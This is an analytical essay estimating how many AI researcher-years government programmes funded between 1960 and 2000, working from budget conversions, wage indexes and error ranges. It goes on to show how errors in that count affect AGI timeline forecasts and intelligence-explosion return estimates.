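The US National Science Foundation (NSF) has sponsored a survey of research in American firms since 1953. *Research and Development in Industry* (Wolfe, 1996) gives the survey's results for cost per R&D scientist or engineer from 1983 to 1993. The NSF calculates this by dividing a year's R&D spending by the average number of full-time equivalent scientists and engineers in January of that year and January of the next. The spending also covers technicians, secretaries and supplies, so the result is close to the full cost needed for the conversion.

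| Type of firm | 1984 | 1986 | 1989 | 1993 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All firms | $124,000 | $128,500 | $134,500 | $154,800 |
| Aircraft and missiles | $156,000 | $149,800 | $207,300 | $183,400 |
| Fewer than 500 employees | $55,000 | $70,600 | $66,200 | $91,500 |
| 25,000 employees or more | $143,000 | $154,300 | $168,200 | $197,300 |

DARPA's contractors included firms at both extremes of cost per researcher. Aircraft and missile makers, such as Martin Marietta, which built the driverless vehicle, spent an average of $161,700 per researcher in 1985, 24% more than the average for all firms. Small software companies probably spent less than half as much. The figure for aircraft and missile makers also includes building and testing hardware, so a team that only wrote AI software at one of them may have cost less per researcher than the table shows.

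Individual figures in the survey can jump for reasons unrelated to research. The cost at makers of computers and office machines fell from $173,000 in 1992 to $96,700 in 1993. The survey assigns each company to one industry, by the activity with the largest payroll, and employment in this category also fell, from 473,000 to 273,000. One or more large companies probably changed category. The survey's *Technical Notes* warn that firms interpret the definitions and keep their accounts differently, which makes the figures better indicators of changes than of absolute levels.

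The type of employer matters a good deal for Strategic Computing, which spent about 60% of its money in industry. If a researcher-year cost $160,000 in industry, and the other 40% went to university groups at $80,000, a million dollars paid for 3.75 researcher-years in industry and 5 at universities. The average cost was then about $114,000, and industry had 43% of the researchers with 60% of the money.

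Weighting the two prices by their shares of the money would give an average of $128,000 per researcher-year, which is too high because a dollar buys more research time at a university. Using the university price for the whole programme would overstate the number of researchers by 43%, a larger error. An analyst could easily make this mistake by taking the cost of ARPA's university groups in the 1970s and adjusting it only for inflation.

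### Mainframes and Lisp machines

AI laboratories needed expensive computers. The memory that MIT's AI Group helped choose in the 1960s cost $400,000, as much as about 19 researcher-years at a university then, but many people used it at once. If 40 people shared it for five years, it cost $2,000 per person per year, or roughly a tenth of a researcher-year. The rest of the computer would add to that.

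In the 1980s researchers wanted Lisp machines, each of which served only one person at a time. According to Good Science Project's *Strategic Computing's Machine Acquisition Program*, DARPA had the Information Sciences Institute at the University of Southern California buy them in bulk for Strategic Computing's researchers. The institute's first purchase, in March 1984, was 30 machines from Symbolics for $2.8 million, or about $93,000 each.

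Lisp machines normally sold for $50,000 to $100,000, and the institute usually negotiated discounts of 35% to 45%. Symbolics at first offered no steep discount on its machines, though it once agreed to provide $495,000 worth of maintenance for $76,176. The institute charged DARPA only about 2% of the value of its purchases for handling them, which included running new machines for a month or two to find faults.

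By the end of 1985 the programme had spent over $8 million. If all the money spent after the first order went on machines at $30,000 to $60,000 each, the programme had bought roughly 120 to 200 machines.

The next table gives the price of one machine as a fraction of a researcher-year in 1985. It assumes that a typical discounted machine cost $45,000. By 1986 most researchers preferred general-purpose workstations, which cost a third or a quarter as much as Lisp machines at full price, so the table uses $21,000 for a workstation.

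| Machine | University group ($80,000) | Average firm ($130,000) | Defence contractor ($160,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symbolics, first order ($93,000) | 1.16 | 0.72 | 0.58 |
| Discounted Lisp machine ($45,000) | 0.56 | 0.35 | 0.28 |
| Workstation ($21,000) | 0.26 | 0.16 | 0.13 |

A machine lasts for several years, so its yearly cost is lower than its purchase price. Spread over four years, a $93,000 machine cost about $23,000 a year, a little over a quarter of the cost of a researcher-year at a university. Many of these machines were obsolete after two years, which doubled their yearly cost.

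This still made little difference to the programme as a whole. DARPA spent over $15 million on the machines between 1984 and 1992, 1.5% of Strategic Computing's $1 billion and about 7% of the roughly $200 million that went to AI technology. Contractors may have bought other machines with their own grants.

As with the memory at MIT, an analyst should leave the machines in the budget if the cost of a researcher-year includes equipment, and subtract them if it covers only people. Strategic Computing's AI technology budget apparently left out the Lisp machines, which were bought with money for shared equipment. Dividing that budget by a researcher-year cost that includes equipment therefore underestimates the number of researchers, probably by less than a tenth.

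### Prices or wages

A cost from 1985 has to be adjusted before it can be used for 1965. The consumer price index is the most familiar measure, but it tracks what households buy, which differs from what laboratories buy. The GDP price index covers everything the economy produces, including machinery and government services. Neither index measures the cost of hiring a researcher, whose pay can rise faster than prices when the whole economy becomes more productive.

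Bloom and colleagues divide research spending by the wage of skilled workers rather than by a price index. Their reasoning also covers laboratories that buy equipment and materials. In the growth models they use, wages and output per person rise together over the long run. If an economy with a fixed population spends a constant share of its output on research, dividing by the wage therefore gives a constant number of "effective" researchers. Dividing by a price index would make research effort appear to rise every year, even though its share of the economy had not changed.

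The method also weights people by their pay. If a field hires its best researchers first and less talented people later at lower salaries, the later hires add less to the total. For studying productivity, this is better than counting researcher-years, which gives a mediocre year the same weight as a brilliant one.

The OECD points out that the result is not a headcount. Dividing $1 million by the $45,000 salary in the budget above gives 22 effective researchers, but dividing it by the full cost gives fewer than 9. One solution is to take one year's full cost from the NSF survey and use wages only to adjust it for other years.

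There is good evidence that wages are suitable for this. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2019), in *Online Appendix to "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, compare their wage-adjusted spending with the number of full-time equivalent researchers in the United States and find the two series very similar. This result is for the whole country, and a single field could differ. For example, if equipment fell from 20% of an AI laboratory's spending to 5%, the laboratory could employ 19% more people with no change in its wage-adjusted budget.

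As more people went to college, the average graduate may have become less talented. If so, the economists' series for graduates' earnings understates how fast pay rose for researchers of a given quality. The economists therefore also try adding 1% a year to wage growth, and using GDP per person in place of wages. Their conclusions hardly change, because the trends they study are so large.

The table shows how many researcher-years $1 million would buy in each year. Every row is based on the 1985 cost of $130,200 per researcher-year, adjusted for the other years.

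| Index | 1965 | 1985 | 1995 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer prices | 26 | 7.7 | 5.4 |
| GDP prices | 24 | 7.7 | 5.8 |
| Graduates' earnings | 29 | 7.7 | 5.5 |
| GDP per person | 37 | 7.7 | 4.9 |

The row for graduates' earnings is an estimate. In the economists' study of computer chips from 1971 to 2014, research productivity falls by 6.8% a year when calculated with graduates' earnings and by 5.6% with GDP per person. This implies that GDP per person grew about 1.2 percentage points a year faster than earnings. The row is calculated on the assumption that the gap was the same from 1965 to 1995.

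Using the 1985 price without adjustment would cause a far larger error than adjusting it with the wrong index. At that price, $1 million would buy 7.7 researcher-years in 1965, about a quarter of the number we get by adjusting the price for graduates' earnings. Using consumer prices instead of earnings changes the 1965 number by only about 10%, because American graduates' pay did not rise much faster than prices in this period.

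Romer's figures allow a rough check on the 1960s. Late in that decade, about 0.8% of the American labour force of about 80 million, or 640,000 people, were scientists and engineers in R&D. The country spent about $25 billion a year on R&D, or $39,000 for each of them. Adjusting the 1985 cost back to 1968 gives $41,000 by graduates' earnings, $42,000 by consumer prices, $47,000 by GDP prices and $34,000 by GDP per person. The earnings adjustment comes closest to $39,000, but that figure includes universities and government laboratories, so the industrial cost may have been somewhat higher.

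For the 1990s, all four indexes overstate the cost of a researcher-year. The NSF table *R&D funds per full-time equivalent (FTE) R&D scientist or engineer* gives $188,900 for 2001, close to the $200,000 that Romer assumes for hiring and equipping a research worker at about that time. Steady growth between the 1993 and 2001 figures implies about $163,000 in 1995, whereas the indexes give $171,000 to $205,000. Over the same period, the survey began to cover small firms more fully, which may have held the average down. For years with a survey figure, using that figure is better than adjusting one from another year.

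### When more money raises pay

A sudden increase in funding can raise researchers' pay instead of their numbers. Romer explains this with an equation in which spending equals the number of researchers multiplied by their average wage. Training a scientist takes years, and if the number of scientists is fixed in the meantime, employers who receive more money can only compete for the same people, so the whole increase goes into wages.

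Goolsbee's *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?* (1998) tested this with data on scientists' pay from the Current Population Survey, a large government household survey. Federal R&D spending rose by 11% as a share of GDP between 1980 and 1984, during the Reagan administration's defence build-up. Romer quotes estimates that this raised physicists' pay by 6.2% and aeronautical engineers' pay by 5%. Goolsbee concludes that, because of the higher wages, the usual estimates of how well R&D policy works may be 30% to 50% too high.

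The effect was strongest in fields close to defence. *Rerouting the Pork Barrel*, an article about Goolsbee's study, adds that mining, civil, industrial and chemical engineers did not get the same pay increases. Firms with no government contracts were affected too. A computer manufacturer, for instance, had to pay more for electrical engineers because it competed with federal projects for them.

AI seems at first an even stronger case, because federal AI funding rose about 2.8-fold from 1984 to 1988 (counting only the AI technology part of Strategic Computing) and the field had few trained people. If ignoring the pay effect overstated the number of *added* researchers by 30% to 50%, the estimated total number of researchers for 1988 would be 17% to 27% too high.

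The effect may have been smaller for AI. AI was a small part of computer science, so it could recruit from neighbouring subjects without raising pay across the market. Universities set students' stipends for all departments. Romer shows that foreign students responded strongly to demand. Their share of American master's degrees in mathematics and computer science rose from 11% in 1975 to 35% in 1995.

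The NSF survey partly supports both sides. Between 1983 and 1988, the cost per researcher rose by 14% across all firms, less than consumer prices did, but by 35% at aircraft and missile makers. That fits Goolsbee's finding about defence, although more expensive equipment or changes in the survey's sample could also explain the larger rise. The pay effect was therefore probably small at university AI groups and larger at DARPA's big contractors.

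A price for one researcher-year already includes any higher pay if it comes from a survey of the same kind of employer in the same year. An analyst who instead adjusts an older price by the earnings of all graduates would miss a pay increase confined to AI or defence, and so underestimate the cost.

A surge in funding can also reduce how much research gets done in each paid researcher-year. Freeman and Van Reenen (2009), in *What If Congress Doubled R&D Spending on the Physical Sciences?*, studied the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), whose budget doubled from 1998 to 2003 and then stopped growing. They found that the rapid rise and the slowdown after it caused substantial problems for researchers, who, for example, submitted more proposals when funders offered fewer grants. In the mid-1980s, AI funding grew faster than the NIH budget later did, and DARPA cut AI funding sharply at the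 end of the decade. Some of the researcher-years DARPA paid for around 1989 were probably spent looking for the next grant.

### Costs by decade and employer

The table gives the cost of a researcher-year in the United States in the middle of each decade, in thousands of current dollars. The figures for firms in the 1980s come from the NSF survey, except that the low estimate for defence contractors uses the average for all firms, in case AI teams needed less hardware than other projects. The high estimate for defence contractors is the average for the four companies that spent most on R&D. The low and high estimates for other firms are the figures for small and very large companies, respectively.

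The university figures depend on the invented budget. The low estimate assumes four students for each staff researcher and counts each student as a full researcher, while the high estimate assumes there are none.

The figures for the 1960s and 1970s are all 1980s figures adjusted by graduates' earnings. The figures for the 1990s grow in line with the NSF's average cost, starting from 1993 for firms and 1985 for universities. The university rows are the least reliable, which matters because universities did most of ARPA's early AI research. These costs don't apply to Britain or Japan, where pay was different.

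| Decade | Employer | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960s | University group | 15 | 21 | 31 |
| 1960s | Firms in general | 19 | 35 | 41 |
| 1960s | Defence contractor | 35 | 43 | 60 |
| 1970s | University group | 27 | 39 | 56 |
| 1970s | Firms in general | 34 | 63 | 75 |
| 1970s | Defence contractor | 63 | 77 | 109 |
| 1980s | University group | 55 | 80 | 117 |
| 1980s | Firms in general | 70 | 130 | 155 |
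| 1980s | Defence contractor | 130 | 160 | 225 |
| 1990s | University group | 70 | 100 | 145 |
| 1990s | Firms in general | 95 | 160 | 205 |
| 1990s | Defence contractor | 160 | 190 | 265 |

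## Adding the programmes together, and what the error does to a forecast

Dividing each programme's AI spending by the cost per researcher-year for its decade and type of employer gives its researcher-years. Adding the Soviet estimate, which was based on the number of people, brings the total to about 19,000 to 61,000 researcher-years of AI between 1960 and 2000. The central estimate, the geometric mean of those two figures, is 34,000, or the work of only 850 people over forty years.

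### Converting and adding

Each row of the table uses a single cost, so its low and high results differ only because the spending estimates differ. For ARPA before 1983, this is the cost for university groups, which did most of the work. The figure for 1980 to 1982 lies between the costs for the mid-1970s and mid-1980s. From 1983, the ARPA cost is the mixed cost for a programme with 60% of its money in industry, or $114,000 in the 1980s and $140,000 in the 1990s.

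The foreign costs are rougher estimates. The ¥20 million for Japan includes some allowance for machines as well as pay, and the ¥7.5 million for the 1970s is a guess that allows for lower wages. Alvey's £33,000 is the programme's cost divided by its own number of participants, which is a poor method, but no better British figure is available. The ESPRIT cost rises from 100,000 to 125,000 ECU for the later phases, roughly in line with American costs.

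| Programme | AI spending, low to high | Cost of a researcher-year | Researcher-years, low | Researcher-years, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARPA, 1963–1969 | $20–70 million | $21,000 | 950 | 3,330 |
| ARPA, 1970–1979 | $60–135 million | $39,000 | 1,540 | 3,460 |
| ARPA, 1980–1982 | $30–85 million | $60,000 | 500 | 1,420 |
| DARPA, 1983–1990 | $322–684 million | $114,000 | 2,820 | 6,000 |
| DARPA, 1991–2000 | $260–860 million | $140,000 | 1,860 | 6,140 |
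| Japan, pattern recognition, 1971–1980 | ¥11–22 billion | ¥7.5 million | 1,470 | 2,930 |
| Japan, Fifth Generation, 1982–1992 | ¥18–54 billion | ¥20 million | 900 | 2,700 |
| Japan, Real World Computing, 1992–2000 | ¥27–54 billion | ¥20 million | 1,350 | 2,700 |
| Alvey, 1983–1988 | £31–88 million | £33,000 | 940 | 2,670 |
| ESPRIT, first two phases | 210–785 million ECU | 100,000 ECU | 2,100 | 7,850 |
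| ESPRIT, last two phases | 220–785 million ECU | 125,000 ECU | 1,760 | 6,280 |
| Soviet Union, 1960–2000 | Counted as people | None needed | 2,850 | 15,200 |
| Less overlap of Alvey and ESPRIT | | | −30 | −120 |
| **Total** | | | **about 19,000** | **about 61,000** |

The overlap is small, assuming that Britain did 18% of the AI work in ESPRIT's first phase and that a fifth of the British hours also appeared in Alvey's accounts. Even if all the British hours had appeared in both, the high total would fall by only about 600. The table leaves out companies' own research accounts, the main source of double counting. The missile defence money that passed through Strategic Computing went mainly to computer architectures, which the DARPA rows leave out.

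The United States and the Soviet Union each account for about 30% of the gap between the two totals, and ESPRIT for another 25%. The Soviet range is that wide even though the estimate needed no prices or exchange rates.

### How large the error is

With each error expressed as its high value divided by its low one, the combined factor for independent errors is, as before,

**exp √[(ln a)² + (ln b)² + (ln c)²]**

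where *a*, *b* and *c* are the factors for the AI share, the cost and the amount spent. With illustrative factors of 3, 1.5 and 1.2, the answer is about 3.3. The AI share alone already gives 3, so the other two hardly matter.

The programmes' records support somewhat larger factors. The high total in the table is 3.2 times the low one, mostly because of differences in what is counted as AI. A factor of 2 seems right for cost, because estimates for an American university group in the 1980s run from $55,000 to $117,000, and those for ESPRIT vary about as much. In the best spending records, Japan's yearly budgets agree with the printed total to within 1%, and the two figures for Strategic Computing in 1988 differ by only 15%. But there are no totals for DARPA's AI work after 1996 or for ESPRIT's last phase, so a factor of 1.3 is safer for spending.

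| Source of error | Illustrative factor | Factor the records support | Share of the supported uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI share | 3 | 3.2 | 71% |
| Cost of a researcher-year | 1.5 | 2 | 25% |
| Money spent | 1.2 | 1.3 | 4% |
| **Combined, if independent** | **3.3** | **4.0** | |
| Combined, if all err the same way | 5.4 | 8.3 | |

A factor of 4 from low to high means a factor of 2 on either side of the central estimate, which gives a range of 17,000 to 68,000 researcher-years. This range slightly overstates the error, because the cost does not affect the Soviet row and the 3.2 already includes some uncertainty about money, such as whether firms paid their half of Alvey.

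The errors in the programme estimates are probably not independent, because the largest is one of definition. An analyst who counts parallel computers as AI in Japan's programme will presumably count them in Britain's too, which would push both estimates in the same direction. Treating the errors as independent, so that an overestimate for Japan might offset an underestimate for ESPRIT, would narrow the range further, to about 10,000 either way, but would probably understate the total error.

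### What the total omits

The table leaves out many AI researchers, including some who worked for American agencies other than DARPA. According to Goldstein's figures, which the National Research Council reprints by agency, those agencies spent about $310 million on AI from 1984 to 1988. At the mixed cost of $114,000 per researcher-year, that is 2,700 researcher-years, compared with 2,100 to 4,400 for DARPA over the same five years. By 1988, agencies outside the Department of Defense were spending almost as much on basic AI research ($35 million) as DARPA was ($36 million). Goldstein's definition of AI may be broad, but the omission would be large even under a narrower one.

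The French and German national programmes are also missing, as is British work outside Alvey, including the roughly 900 researcher-years assumed for 1965 to 1982.

A third group worked at universities without a grant from any of these programmes. According to the National Research Council, federal money made up roughly 70% of American universities' research funding in computer science and electrical engineering from 1976, so other sources added more than 40% to what the government paid. At leading departments such as MIT's and Stanford's, over half of the graduate students in computer science had federal support, but a large minority did not, and some of them must have written theses on AI. The programme budgets also omit most of professors' research time during term.

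Spending by company laboratories is harder to estimate. IBM helped start the field, but an internal report of about 1960 argued against broad support for AI, and other firms cut back during the 1960s when they realised that products were many years away. They later resumed AI research on a large scale. The National Research Council counts about 100 AI-related patents issued in the United States in 1985 and more than 900 in 1996, nearly all of them held by private firms. IBM had the most, followed by Hitachi. Part of the rise came from new rules that made algorithms easier to patent, so the rise is not a measure of research effort. Still, company research probably grew in a decade when DARPA's AI spending did not.

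All of these omissions make the total too low. A figure for all AI research before 2000 could easily be twice 34,000, although that doubling is a judgement rather than a calculation.

### The dissertation check

A check on the total should use evidence other than budgets. One candidate is the National Research Council's yearly count of American doctoral dissertations in AI and related fields from 1956 to 1995. The council took the data from a commercial database, Dissertation Abstracts Online, and published the series as graphs without a table of yearly values, so a precise comparison would have to start from the database. But the budgets still predict the shape of the series.

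On the central figures, ARPA paid for about 250 researcher-years of AI a year in the 1960s, 230 in the 1970s and 280 from 1980 to 1982. The number rose to 510 a year for 1983 to 1990 and fell to 340 in the 1990s. If a doctorate takes about five years, the number of dissertations should climb during the 1960s from almost nothing, stay fairly level from the early 1970s to the mid-1980s, and rise steeply around 1988. It should still be high in 1995, when the series ends, because the fall in funding would take several years to show. The early climb at least fits the council's remark that enrolments at each of the main AI centres grew rapidly in the first decade of ARPA's support.

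The budgets also imply a rough number of AI doctorates. Under the mixed cost, universities had about 57% of the researchers in the 1980s, or 290 researcher-years a year. If each staff researcher had two students, and each student counted as three-quarters of a researcher, there were about 230 students at a time. If a fifth of them finished each year, DARPA's money would have produced just under 50 AI doctorates a year.

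If the estimates and the dissertation counts rose and fell together, that would be good evidence that the estimates have the timing right. It would not show whether their level is right, since counting three times too many researchers in every year leaves the shape unchanged. The two series would also not be fully independent. ARPA's grants supported many of the students who wrote the dissertations, and whoever decided which dissertations belonged to "AI and related fields" had the same trouble defining the field as someone sorting a budget.

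A mismatch might be more informative. Suppose dissertations rose steeply throughout the 1970s while the estimated number of researcher-years ARPA paid for stayed constant. Either other funders supported the growth, or the estimated cost of a researcher-year in the 1970s is too high and ARPA paid for more of them than estimated. Steep growth after 1990 would point to other funders too, but it could also mean that more students had begun to describe their work as AI. The dissertation counts can't be used to check the estimates for Japan, Europe or the Soviet Union, which together make up over half of the total.

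### The chance of success after N failures

Davidson has a rule for how much past failure should lower the chance of success. It treats each unit of research as a trial that might produce AGI, with a chance of success that is the same for every trial but unknown. If a trial is one researcher-year, and N researcher-years have passed without success, the chance that the next one succeeds is

**1 / (N + 1/p)**

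where *p* is the chance that the forecaster would have given the very first researcher-year. The forecaster in effect starts with 1/*p* imaginary trials, one of them a success, and each real failure adds one to the number of trials. On this rule, the forecaster initially gives AGI an even chance of arriving within about 1/*p* researcher-years.

Whether N matters depends on how it compares with 1/*p*. The table gives the chance for the next researcher-year, as forecast at the end of 2000, using the low, central and high estimates of N.

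| First-trial chance, *p* | N = 17,000 | N = 34,000 | N = 68,000 | Largest chance ÷ smallest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 18,000 | 1 in 35,000 | 1 in 69,000 | 3.8 |
| 1 in 30,000 | 1 in 47,000 | 1 in 64,000 | 1 in 98,000 | 2.1 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,017,000 | 1 in 1,034,000 | 1 in 1,068,000 | 1.05 |

The forecaster in the first row was very optimistic in 1956, giving a hundred researchers an even chance of building AGI in ten years. The failures far outweigh that initial estimate, so a fourfold error in N changes the forecast by nearly a factor of four. The forecaster in the last row always expected the problem to take around a million researcher-years. This forecaster learns very little from 34,000 researcher-years of failure, and the forecast would be almost the same if the true number were 17,000 or 68,000.

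The general form of the rule also includes a number of imaginary successes, which controls how fast the forecaster learns from failure. Davidson prefers values from 0.5 to 1. Moving from 1 to 0.5, with *p* unchanged, has exactly the same effect on the estimated chance of success in the next trial as doubling N. Davidson chooses the value largely by intuition, and this choice can therefore change the answer as much as an error at the edge of the range for the budgets.

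### How much of the work came before 2000

A forecast made in 2026 has to include the work since 2000. If research effort grows continuously at a rate *g*, the share of all work up to 2026 that was done before 2000 is *e*^(−26*g*). This share is about 7% if *g* is 10% a year, and about 27% if *g* is 5%. The formula assumes that the growth extends back indefinitely. Starting the count in 1956 lowers the 27% to 25% and hardly changes the 7%.

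| | Growth of 10% a year | Growth of 5% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the work done before 2000 | 7% | 27% |
| Total to 2026, if 34,000 came before 2000 | 458,000 | 125,000 |
| Total to 2026, if 17,000 came before 2000 and later work is unchanged | 441,000 | 108,000 |
| Total to 2026, if 68,000 came before 2000 and later work is unchanged | 492,000 | 159,000 |

The fourfold error in the early work shrinks to a 12% error in the total with 10% growth, and to 47% with 5% growth.

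The faster rate looks closer to the truth. The data Davidson collects include a count of 22,400 people who published AI research in 2019. Growth of 10% a year from the central estimate implies about 22,700 researcher-years in 2019, while growth of 5% implies only 4,400. The close match at 10% is partly luck. Many of the 22,400 also did other work, so the count overstates researcher-years, and the estimate for the years before 2000 is too low because it leaves out most company research. But even if these people spent only half their time on AI, their work in 2019 alone equalled a third of the central estimate for all the programmes from 1960 to 2000.

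### Errors in every year, and errors in the early years

An error of the same proportion in every year partly cancels out in a forecast. Suppose an analyst defines AI too broadly and so counts twice as many researcher-years, both in the past and in the forecast of future work. The extra past failures lower the estimated chance of success per researcher-year, but the forecast also includes twice as many researcher-years. Under the rule above, the chance of at least one success in the next M researcher-years is about M / (N + 1/*p* + M).

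In a hypothetical case where N, M and 1/*p* are all 500,000, the chance is 33%. Doubling both N and M raises it to 40%. The two doublings only partly cancel because the forecaster chose 1/*p* without looking at the data, so it stays the same. If 1/*p* were only 1,000, the chance would be 50% with or without the doubling. If work before 2000 made up 7% of N and the analyst doubled only that work, the chance would fall from 33.3% to 32.6%.

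Davidson rejects treating each researcher-year as one trial, because this ignores diminishing returns. If the number of researchers grows exponentially, each year contains more trials than the last. After a thousand years of growing effort and constant failure, the forecaster would be as confident as ever of success in the next year, which seems absurd.

Davidson's preferred trial is a 1% increase in the total number of researcher-years so far. This choice follows from a standard model of research in which technology improves in proportion to the number of researchers, while past progress makes further progress easier or harder. In that model, each 1% increase in cumulative research improves the technology by a constant percentage. If each such improvement has the same chance of producing AGI, each 1% increase in research also has the same chance.

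The number of trials between two dates is then ln(N₂/N₁) / ln(1.01), where N₁ and N₂ are the totals at those dates. An error that doubles every year's work doubles both totals and leaves the ratio unchanged, so under this version of the rule the number of trials depends only on the growth of N, not its level.

This makes the early years more important in one way. At a steady rate of growth, every year contains the same number of trials, so the years before 2000 contain about 63% of the trials from 1956 to 2026, but only 7% of the researcher-years. An error confined to those years changes the apparent growth rate. If an analyst compares 1985 with 2020 and counts twice as many researchers as there really were in 1985, but the right number in 2020, measured growth is about 2 percentage points a year too low. The full fourfold range corresponds to a range of 4 percentage points a year in measured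 growth.

Davidson's results show how that affects the probability of AGI by 2036. They use a first-trial chance of 1 in 300 when a trial is one calendar year. Davidson converts this to the new kind of trial by assuming that a typical research field grows at 4.3% a year.

| Assumed growth in AI researcher-years | Probability of AGI by 2036 |
|---|---|
| 3% | 3.2% |
| 7% | 6.0% |
| 11% | 7.9% |
| 16% | 9.7% |
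| 21% | 11% |

Mistaking 11% growth for 7% lowers the forecast from 7.9% to 6.0%. Changing the first-trial chance has a much larger effect. With growth at 11%, the forecast is 13% if that chance is 1 in 100 and 3.3% if it is 1 in 1,000.

The programme estimates can produce a growth error of this size even when the arithmetic is correct. By the central estimates, the programmes together paid for about 340 researcher-years in 1966, 1,700 in 1987 and 1,100 in 1996. That is growth of 8% a year from 1966 to 1987, but only 4% a year from 1966 to 1996. Government programmes did shrink after 1987, but company laboratories, which these figures omit, were probably growing at the time, so the 4% is a poor guide to growth in the whole field.

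The early record can also change the forecast by only a limited amount. When Davidson starts the count in 2000, ignoring every earlier failure, the central forecast based on researcher-years rises from 8% to 10%. The rise is larger, from 15% to 25%, for someone who began with more optimistic assumptions, because early failures count most against people who expected early success.

### What recent forecasts use instead

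The most prominent forecasting work of 2025 and 2026 mostly no longer addresses how long the field has failed. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) extends the trend in the length of coding tasks that AI systems can complete, and adjusts it for changes in the growth of computing power and labour. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) assumes that the number of human researchers will double every year until 2029 and then grow by 10% a year, but it includes no total for past research. Its date for near-complete automation depends most on how quickly software gets harder to improve and how quickly better software turns into automated work. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) has human researchers growing at 4% a year, alongside AI research effort that grows at least fivefold.

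Past research effort does appear in work on a narrower question, whether AI systems that do AI research would make progress speed up or fizzle out. The answer depends largely on the *returns to research*, usually written *r*. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), *r* equals the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort, provided that progress is steady. In simple models where AI does all the research and nothing else holds it back, progress accelerates if *r* is above 1. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses an equation in which technology depends on cumulative research, as Davidson's does, but its condition for an explosion also concerns rates of return, not the total amount of research.

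The measures of effort in this work are recent and fairly crude. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* uses the number of human researchers in the field. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, rely on estimates by Ho and Whitfill, who counted the distinct authors publishing in each of three areas of AI. The central values of *r* range from 1.2 to 1.9, but the 90% interval for one area runs from 0.38 to 2.7. Chan and colleagues point out that defining a field too narrowly gives the wrong *r* unless the excluded neighbouring fields grew at the same rate.

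Cunningham and colleagues measure research effort by the number of staff at leading AI companies, which grew two- to threefold a year between 2022 and 2025, but warn that not all employees are researchers. They would also like to measure effort from spending, as one has to for ARPA or Alvey, but the companies have not published the necessary figures. Even with those figures, they would need a new price index, because the price of computing falls quickly and researchers' wages do not. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) notes that good estimates for frontier AI are hard to get, and uses studies of software in general instead.

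Doubling the total for 1960 to 2000 would change none of these estimates, but the total would matter to someone who tried to measure *r* over the whole history of the field. Suppose technology and research effort had both grown by 10% a year, so that *r* was exactly 1. An analyst who counted too many researchers in the early decades might measure the growth in effort as 8%. They would then put *r* at 1.25 and wrongly infer an explosion instead of steady progress.
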